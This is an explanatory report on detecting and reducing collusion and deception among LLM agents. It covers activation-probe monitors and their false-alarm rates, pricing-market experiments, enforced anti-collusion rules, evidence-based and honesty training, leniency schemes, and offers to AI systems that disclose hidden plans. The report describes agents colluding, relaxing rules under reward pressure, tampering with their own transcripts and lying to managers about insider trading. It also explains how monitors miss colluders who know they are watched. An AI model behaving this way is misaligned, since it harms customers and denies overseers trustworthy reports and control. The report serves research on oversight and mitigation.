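All the colluders in NARCBench had been told to collude. When Rose and colleagues applied the probes to Alice and Bob's task, where the agents had no such instructions, three of the five methods did no better than guessing and the best scored 0.73. The probes may partly detect that an agent is following secret instructions. Alternatively, an agent that relaxes an impractical rule may be in a different state from one that is plotting against its committee, which would support the doubts about calling all of those agents colluders.

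Larger groups were also harder to monitor. With eight Qwen3-32B agents, two of them colluding, the best score on other kinds of work fell from 0.88 to 0.64, although detection of hidden signals stayed almost perfect. In a follow-up by Das and colleagues (2026), the probes still ranked most collusive committees above honest ones when the colluders knew about the monitoring. But they could catch a much smaller share at a fixed threshold, so an operator who didn't adjust it might miss many.

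The monitor must also have access to the activations of every agent in the group. A company that runs all its agents on an open model has this access, and so does a developer if all the agents run on its models. If two water sellers' agents run on models from different developers, neither developer can see both agents' activations, and the sellers' customers can't see those of either agent.

### Why most alarms can be false

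Even an accurate detector will produce mostly false alarms if collusion is rare. Suppose a detector catches 95% of collusive interactions and wrongly flags 5% of honest ones, and 1 interaction in 1,000 is collusive. Out of 100,000 interactions, 100 are collusive, and the detector flags 95 of them. It also flags 4,995 of the 99,900 honest ones. Only 95 of its 5,090 alarms are right, or about 2%. Bayes' rule gives the same answer:

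P(collusion | alarm) = (0.001 × 0.95) / (0.001 × 0.95 + 0.999 × 0.05) ≈ 0.02.

The result depends heavily on how common collusion is:

| Share of interactions that are collusive | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 2% |
| 1 in 100 | 16% |
| 1 in 10 | 68% |
| 1 in 2 | 95% |

The last row resembles NARCBench, where researchers made about half the runs collusive. Nobody knows what share of interactions between deployed agents is collusive. If it is 1 in 1,000, the detector can wrongly flag no more than about 1 in 1,000 honest interactions for half of its alarms to be correct.

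A detector with many false alarms can still be useful for deciding what to examine more closely. In the example, it narrows 100,000 interactions to 5,090 and keeps 95 of the 100 collusive ones. If a second detector with the same error rates but independent errors checked those 5,090, 340 alarms would remain, 27% of them correct. A third such detector would leave 98 alarms, 87% of them correct, and keep 86 of the original 100 cases. Two language models that read the same transcript would probably make many of the same mistakes, so combining a probe with a check on the agents' actions makes more sense.

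False alarms also add up when a monitor checks the same agents round after round, as they do in a large team of reviewers. To avoid this, Rose and colleagues describe a monitor that multiplies together a measure of the evidence from each round and raises an alarm only if the product reaches 20. With a suitable measure, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 1 in 20, however long the monitoring lasts. They haven't yet tested this at scale.

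It is also hard to find out how many cases a detector misses. In the example, 5 collusive interactions remain among the 94,910 that the detector didn't flag. An auditor checking these at random would have to examine about 19,000, on average, for each missed case.

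## Reducing deception and collusion

People can try to reduce deception and collusion by changing the setting in which agents work or the agents themselves. Researchers have tested some changes of each kind. Other proposals are based on methods used against human cartels, and little evidence from AI agents supports them so far.

### A warning, a penalty and a new competitor

*Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) compared three changes to the standard pricing market. The two sellers ran on DeepSeek-V3.1 and received either Fish and colleagues' "profitability" prompt or their "undercutting" prompt. Each version was run seven times with each prompt, and each run lasted 300 rounds.

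One change was a warning in the prompt that a regulator was monitoring the market and that lasting high prices might lead to penalties, though no penalties followed.

Another measure deducted a penalty from profits, modelled on the damages that cartels pay. The simulation added up each seller's overcharges (the amount by which its price exceeded the Nash price, times the units it sold), giving older ones less weight. It multiplied this total by a probability of detection, which rose when prices stayed high. The sellers saw their lower profits but not the reason for them.

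Garra also tried adding a competitor that charged a random price between $1.43 and $1.52 each round, whatever the others did.

| Change | Average price, profitability prompt | Runs above the Nash price | Average price, undercutting prompt | Runs above the Nash price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $1.73 | 7 of 7 | $1.40 | 2 of 7 |
| Warning | $1.58 | 6 of 7 | $1.45 | 4 of 7 |
| Expected damages | $1.51 | 3 of 7 | $1.43 | 2 of 7 |
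| Random competitor | $1.33 | 0 of 7 | $1.29 | 0 of 7 |

The Nash price is $1.47 in the first three rows and $1.39 with the extra competitor. With the profitability prompt, the warning had the smallest effect and the extra competitor had the largest. The smaller differences could be due to chance because there were so few runs, and Garra calls the estimates exploratory.

The damages brought prices close to the competitive level, even though collusion apparently remained profitable. By Garra's formula, two sellers that both stayed at $1.65 would each have kept about $27 a round after damages, compared with $22 at the Nash price. Collusion would have been unprofitable only at prices above about $1.84. Perhaps the sellers reacted to the fall in their profits after they raised prices and never searched for a price that was more profitable even after damages, but a more capable model might find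 one.

The random competitor's effect is easier to understand, because nothing the other sellers did could make it raise its price. The number of sellers alone doesn't explain the result, since three patient sellers settled on $2.00 when Keppo and colleagues put them in a similar market. Garra notes that the test can't show how much of the effect came from disrupting the two sellers' coordination and how much came from ordinary competitive pressure.

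A regulator can make it easier for competitors to enter a market, though it can't easily create one itself. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) gives an example from French mobile phone services. Three operators had coordinated to avoid offering low-cost plans. When a fourth, Free Mobile, entered in 2012, all three launched cheap brands to keep their customers.

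### A written rule and an enforced one

Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, compared a written ban on collusion with an enforced one. They used a Cournot market, in which firms choose how much to produce and total output determines the price. Two firms could each make two products, and they could collude by dividing the market so that each made mostly one.

The firms ran on GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash, in pairs of the same model and of different models. Each of three conditions had 90 runs. In one, the firms had no rule against collusion. In another, their prompts included a ban on collusion and market division.

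In the last condition, software monitored the firms' published output and market shares. It responded to signs of market division with a warning, then with fines of 35%, 75% or 100% of a round's profit, and finally with suspension from the market. Firms that changed their conduct could earn credits that reduced their fines.

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues graded each run by how far the firms' specialisation and market shares exceeded those in the one-round Nash equilibrium.

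| Collusion in the run | No rule | Written ban | Enforced rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Strong or severe | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |

The written ban made little difference, while the enforced rule had a large effect for every model and every pair. But the firms didn't obey the enforced rule from the start. The software issued 303 warnings and 427 fines, sanctioning firms in 81 of the 90 runs.

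Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues explain the difference with a condition for deterrence. If p is the probability that the evidence triggers a sanction, S is the sanction's expected cost and Δπ is the extra profit from colluding, a self-interested firm has no reason to collude when

pS ≥ Δπ.

Each water seller gains $25 a day by colluding at $3.00. If an inspector has a 10% chance of catching a seller each day, the sanction must be at least $250 to deter collusion. Nobody enforced the written ban, so the chance of a sanction was zero, and the ban could work only on a firm that valued following the rule for its own sake.

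It is less certain that the enforced rule restored real competition. The software imposed sanctions based on the same features the researchers used to grade collusion, so a firm could avoid fines and improve its grade by making a little more of its second product. Total profits fell by 16%, but the fines may account for part of that. Firms under enforcement also received a notice each round with their status and advice on how to recover. A test with these notices but no fines would show how much the fines contributed.

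### Why instructions work in some experiments

Whether an instruction against collusion works depends on more than the model. When Keppo and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to avoid collusion, its price fell to $1.04, far below the competitive level. In the Cournot market, however, its average collusion grade rose from 2.93 out of 4 without a rule to 3.60 with the written ban. Grok-4 Fast's grade fell from 3.20 to 2.40 under the same ban.

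One likely reason is that some instructions are easier to apply. A seller can avoid a collusive price by cutting its price, even if it cuts too far. A firm has more trouble telling when it is dividing a market. If one product costs the firm less to make, the firm has an honest reason to make more of that product, and a general ban doesn't specify how much more is acceptable.

Clear instructions can also fail when something else in the setting contradicts them. Alice and Bob had a precise rule about complete logs, but they kept getting feedback that obeying it was a mistake. Models that did the same task without a reward followed the rule.

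Threats can have a similar effect. In *When Agents Collude*, Onyame, Zhou and colleagues (2026) simulated an investment firm whose agents receive a secret tip about a merger. One prompt told the agents to follow the rules and avoid improper actions. But when the scenario also put them under "existential pressure", teams with this prompt traded on the tip and kept lying about it under questioning in 80% of runs.

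Lost profit alone can't explain when agents disobey, because the sellers in Keppo and colleagues' study obeyed even though they gave up most of their profit. But these experiments differ in many ways, and a direct test would vary how clear a rule is and how much pressure agents face to break it within one task.

### Rewarding evidence instead of outcomes

Luo and colleagues trained Qwen3.6-27B to keep the rule in Alice and Bob's task, without changing the agents' memory or the feedback they received. The main difficulty was choosing what to reward.

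Rewarding correct verdicts would teach Alice to accept Bob's work without its log, because the work is usually correct. A natural remedy is an extra penalty, λ, for accepting wrong work. Suppose a right verdict earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 1 point, or 1 + λ points if it accepts wrong work. If Bob's work is correct with probability p, accepting without the log earns p − (1 − p)(1 + λ) on average and rejecting earns (1 − p) − p. Rejecting is better only if

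λ > (4p − 2) / (1 − p).

| Chance that the partner's work is correct | Extra penalty needed to favour rejection |
|---|---|
| 70% | 2.7 |
| 87% | 11.4 |
| 95% | 36 |
| 99% | 196 |

At the agents' accuracy of 87%, the penalty would have to exceed about 11, and it would have to grow as the agents improved. A trainer would also need to know their accuracy on each kind of task. With a very large penalty, rare mistakes would dominate the training.

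Luo and colleagues' method, PROVE, avoids this by rewarding a verdict according to the evidence behind it:

| | Accept | Reject |
|---|---|---|
| Complete log arrived, and this verdict is right | +1 | +1 |
| Complete log arrived, and this verdict is wrong | −1 | −1 |
| Complete log did not arrive | −1 | 0 |

Without the log, rejecting is always better, however accurate Bob is. But an agent that always rejects doesn't earn the most, because it gains nothing from asking for the log. Ordinary code checks whether the log arrived, so the agents can't earn a reward by persuading another model.

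PROVE compares each decision with the same decision in parallel runs of the same tasks. For example, if Alice accepts without the log in one of four runs, with a reward of −1, and rejects in the other three, with a reward of 0, the average reward is −0.25. Her acceptance is 0.75 below average and each rejection is 0.25 above it, so training makes rejection more likely. Each private note receives the reward of the agent's next verdict, which discourages notes that lead to breaking the rule. The steps in which an agent does its own task receive a separate reward for a correct answer. Partway through training, task success was 86.7% with this separate reward and 80.8% without it.

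After 192 practice interactions of six episodes each, Luo and colleagues tested the model on ten new task sequences of ten episodes:

| When the log could not fit | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes in which both agents accepted | 65.0% | 1.0% |
| Verdicts that accepted without the log | 72.5% | 5.5% |
| Verdicts that accepted wrong work | 10.5% | 0.5% |
| Own tasks solved correctly | 87.0% | 87.0% |

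The trained agents still received feedback that most of their rejections were wrong, but they responded with a note relaxing the rule only 32% of the time, compared with 78% before training. They acted on such a note in the next episode 9% of the time, compared with 72% before training. Even with an untrained partner, a trained agent accepted without the log in only 8.5% of its verdicts. The results also held when the researchers reworded the rule or changed the message limit.

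This is strong evidence that training can make an agent keep a particular rule under pressure, but the training doesn't make the rule a good one. When the log can't fit, the trained agents follow the rule by rejecting almost everything, including the 87% of work that is right, so a manager still gets no useful approvals. Repairing the channel, as Cahyono did, would help more. When the log could fit, the trained agents still accepted work without a complete copy in a third of their verdicts, though in many of these cases the log was nearly complete or differed only in formatting.

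Luo and colleagues tested one model, in pairs, on one kind of rule. The method needs a rule that a program can check against evidence, such as "approve the code only after the tests pass". It wouldn't suit a rule that takes judgement to apply, such as "don't mislead the customer". The agents must also be unable to fake the evidence. In the Hugging Face incident, some agents tampered with their own transcripts, so Luo and colleagues suggest cryptographically signed tool outputs or logs that nobody can edit.

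### Training for honesty

A broader approach is to train models to be honest in general and test whether they stay honest in situations their training didn't cover. Onyame and colleagues tried this by training seven open models on examples in which an AI system discloses harmful instructions or admits to earlier dishonesty. None of the examples involved insider trading.

They then tested the models in the simulated investment firm, as a single agent or as a team of three. In the team, Maya gathered information, Noah recommended a trade, and Elena made the decision and reported to a manager. The manager then asked directly whether they had known about the merger in advance.

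The second stage of training was *distillation*, in which a student model learns to imitate a teacher's probabilities for each next word. The teacher was the smallest model in each family, after training on the honest examples. The student wrote its own answers, and at each word the training measured the distance between the two models' predictions:

D = Σ s(v) × ln(s(v) / t(v)),

where s(v) and t(v) are the probabilities that the student and teacher give to word v. Suppose the manager's question leaves only "no" and "yes" as possible next words. If the student gives them 80% and 20% and the teacher 10% and 90%, D is 1.36. If the student moves to 20% and 80%, D falls to 0.04. Because the student learns from its own answers, the teacher can correct it at the points where it would actually go wrong.

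| Training | Single agent lied to the end | Team lied to the end |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31% | 62% |
| Honest examples | 16% | 30% |
| Honest examples, then distillation | 6% | 15% |

These percentages cover all runs, including those in which nobody traded on the tip. Training on honest examples reduced the share of teams that made the trade from 68% to 37%. Among teams that traded, the share that lied to the end fell from about nine in ten to about eight in ten. The training therefore worked mostly by preventing the misconduct, and did much less to make agents confess to it.

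On average, distillation further reduced sustained deception for every model. This is encouraging because a small model may be easier for people to check than a large one, and the student was larger than its teacher in four of the seven cases and the same size in the other three. Scores on three tests of knowledge and reasoning fell by at most 3.2 points.

The method was less reliable in some situations. When Llama-3.1-8B worked in a team with a high risk of being caught, 12% of runs ended in sustained deception after honest examples alone and 14% after distillation. Under existential pressure, teams still lied to the end in 28% of runs after both stages, down from 87%.

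Onyame and colleagues conclude that working in a team increases deception. Part of the increase may come from how the researchers divided the work, because Maya's role included passing on private market signals as well as public ones. Her teammates could have taken this as permission to use the tip. The deception rates also depend on a single AI judge, and the tested models are much less capable than the leading systems of 2026.

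Developers' training may also be making some models harder to misuse. GPT-5.2 almost always refused to promote the conspiracy theories that GPT-4o had promoted, though this comparison can't show which part of the training made the difference. A model that refuses requests to deceive might also still lie when lying would help it with its own task.

### Leniency and whistleblowing

Competition authorities usually combine fines with leniency schemes, which spare the first cartel member to confess. Idowu and colleagues describe how the truck maker MAN avoided a fine of about €1.2 billion in 2016 by revealing a cartel. They propose adapting such schemes to AI agents.

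An invented example shows how leniency can break up a cartel. Two water sellers each expect to earn an extra $1,000 by colluding. The fine is $5,000, and there is a 10% chance that the authorities will discover the cartel without a report. If both keep quiet, each expects to gain $1,000 − $500 = $500. If only one reports, it pays no fine and the other pays the full fine. If both report, each has an even chance of being first and so avoiding the fine.

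A seller that thinks its rival will report with probability r expects 500(1 − r) − 5,000r if it keeps quiet and −2,500r if it reports. Reporting is better once r exceeds 1/6, so a modest suspicion is enough to start a race to confess.

Two copies of one model may not race to report. If each expects the other to make the same choice, it compares $500 for keeping quiet with an average loss of $2,500 for reporting. Leniency would then be least effective between agents that reason most alike.

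The effect of the reward also depends on who receives it. If a confession improves only the agent's score, the agent's owner may prefer an agent that keeps quiet and preserves the cartel's profits. Exempting the owner from the fine gives them a reason to deploy an agent that reports the cartel.

Idowu and colleagues also describe a scheme by Banerjee (2023) in which a platform promises to compensate the first seller that cuts a collusive price if the others punish it. The scheme doesn't require a confession. In the water market, A could earn $150 on the first day by charging $2.50. If B then matched that price, the platform would raise A's profit from $75 back to $100 a day. Neither A nor B would lose money by undercutting the other, so in theory prices would fall immediately and the platform would never pay. But the platform must be able to recognise a collusive price, or sellers could stage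 a price war to collect the compensation.

Idowu and colleagues also suggest whistleblowing agents. These could be ordinary participants that earn a bounty for exposing others, or separate agents that only watch. Both create an incentive to make false reports. If the reward is generous, agents might even take turns colluding and confessing. Colluders could also retaliate by excluding an agent that previously reported them. A platform could limit false reports by paying only for evidence it can check, and limit retaliation by keeping the reporter's identity secret.

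An agent that doesn't recognise its behaviour as collusion can't confess to it. This is a serious problem in cases of tacit price collusion, but less so when an agent knowingly breaks a rule. Some agents in the Hugging Face attack thought they had no way to alert a person. Giving such agents a complaints channel, like the one in Google DeepMind's experiment, and testing its effect would take few resources.

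### Sanctions and the problem of identity

Idowu and colleagues list several sanctions a platform could impose on agents that collude: lowering their scores, taking away their tools or communication channels, or excluding them from the market. They also describe a simulation by Chica and colleagues (2024) in which programs that learned prices by trial and error colluded less as the penalty for charging above the market average grew. Collusion almost disappeared when the penalty was large.

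Outside a simulation, an agent can avoid being linked to its past behavior. For example, a developer could withdraw "Model A" from a market and return the next day with a slightly altered copy under another name. Idowu and colleagues say there is no agreed point at which such a copy becomes a different agent. It can also be hard to tell which agent, or which part of its training, caused the collusion.

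Penalising the owner avoids some of these problems, because a firm can't change its identity as easily as its software. Idowu and colleagues worry that this may be unfair to a firm that never intended its agents to collude. That is a good reason to start with an order to fix the software. But if owners could always keep the profits from collusion, they would have little reason to look for it.

### Different models and shorter memories

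Idowu and colleagues recommend using agents from different developers and regularly changing which agents work together. These measures resemble Drexler's conditions for keeping AI systems from colluding. The evidence for using different models is mixed. Keppo and colleagues found less collusion between a language model and a simpler learning program. In the Cournot market, however, the average grade was 3.2 for pairs of different language models and 3.0 for pairs of the same one. Cahyono found that collusion usually returned when a different model replaced one partner and the reward continued. Mixing language models therefore may not remove a shared incentive to collude.

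The experiments with Alice and Bob provide better support for limiting memory, but this makes agents forget useful things, such as which suppliers deliver late. Cahyono's results suggest that a memory wipe protects only temporarily if the reward for breaking the rule remains.

A platform can limit what agents learn about each other, for example by delaying information about rivals' prices or releasing only averages. The European Commission used a related remedy for container shipping, where companies had been signalling future price rises through public announcements. The companies had to stop publishing non-binding price intentions.

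These limits can also make legitimate cooperation harder. For example, two hospital agents that can't exchange messages may both order the same supplies. Idowu and colleagues add that measures against collusion can undermine each other. An agent without a communication channel may have no way to report misconduct, and information spread across many separate systems is harder to audit.

### Certification before deployment

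Authorities could require a pricing agent to pass a test before it makes decisions in a real market. Idowu and colleagues propose testing in stages. Agents would start in simulations, move to small trials with limited stakes, and enter full use only after showing that they resist collusion. Outside evaluators would review them before their use expanded.

The certificate would have to cover much more than the model, because certifying the model alone would give little indication of the prices customers will pay. In Garra's market, changing the prompt lowered the average price from $1.73 to $1.40. The same agent might also behave differently with another rival, with access to more price data or after an update.

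Small trials in real markets would reduce the risk that an agent behaves well only because it recognises a test, as would continuing to check its prices afterwards with an audit like Hartline and colleagues'. Researchers could test whether certification works by comparing the later conduct of agents that passed with that of agents that narrowly failed. This would require regulators to let some of the failed agents operate in a limited trial.

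### Offers to AI systems that disclose misconduct

People could also make an offer directly to an AI system that may have goals of its own. If the system reveals a plan to deceive its users, for example, a developer might promise not to delete it or to spend some money on something it values. Such an offer makes sense only if the system has fairly stable goals, which is uncertain for language models.

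Suppose a hidden plan has a 10% chance of success and would be worth 100 units to the system if it succeeded, so it is worth 10 on average. The developer offers 20 units for disclosing it. If the system believes the promise with probability b, disclosure is worth 20b, and the system should accept only if b is above 50%. Raising the offer to 40 lowers this threshold to 25%, but the system may be less likely to believe a very generous offer from a developer who can't be held to it.

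The system has good reasons to doubt the developer's promise. The developer controls most of what the system sees and may have tested it with invented scenarios before. The developer could take the information and then retrain the system, which couldn't go to court and might not know whether the promise had been kept. The same problem makes a cartel member's promise worthless in a single round, but here the developer is the one who needs to be credible.

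A developer could make its promise more credible by publishing it, giving an outside organisation the money in advance and keeping a public record of earlier promises. Future models might learn about that record from their training data. A developer that makes false offers to catch dishonest systems could make later, genuine offers harder to believe. The payment also mustn't be so large that a system gains by planning misconduct in order to disclose it.

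### Favouring skills that are hard to misuse

Dafoe and colleagues propose that researchers concentrate on skills that help cooperation more than coercion. One candidate is the ability to use a trusted mediator. The two agents that each commit to demanding $80 out of $100 could instead let a mediator give them $50 each. Both would have to agree to use the mediator, so neither could use it to threaten the other.

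A mediator that makes it harder for its users to coerce each other could also help them collude against their customers. For example, two sellers could ask it to choose a price for both, which is close to what the US Justice Department accused landlords of doing through RealPage.

Verifiable observations can also help sellers collude. They make it harder for a supplier to deceive a buyer, but a seller that can check its rival's prices can tell when the rival undercuts a cartel. In a study by Keppo and colleagues, DeepSeek sellers charged less when one of them couldn't see the other's prices. The benefit depends on who can verify what, so a platform might let buyers check the quality of goods without showing sellers each other's private discounts.

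None of the experiments described here shows that a skill helps cooperation more than it helps deception or coercion. PROVE comes closest, because demanding evidence before approving work has few obvious uses for a deceiver. But Luo and colleagues measured only whether their agents followed the rule and completed their tasks. To test this properly, researchers would need to train agents in a skill and then measure how much it improved their ability to cooperate honestly, to deceive, and to collude against outsiders.
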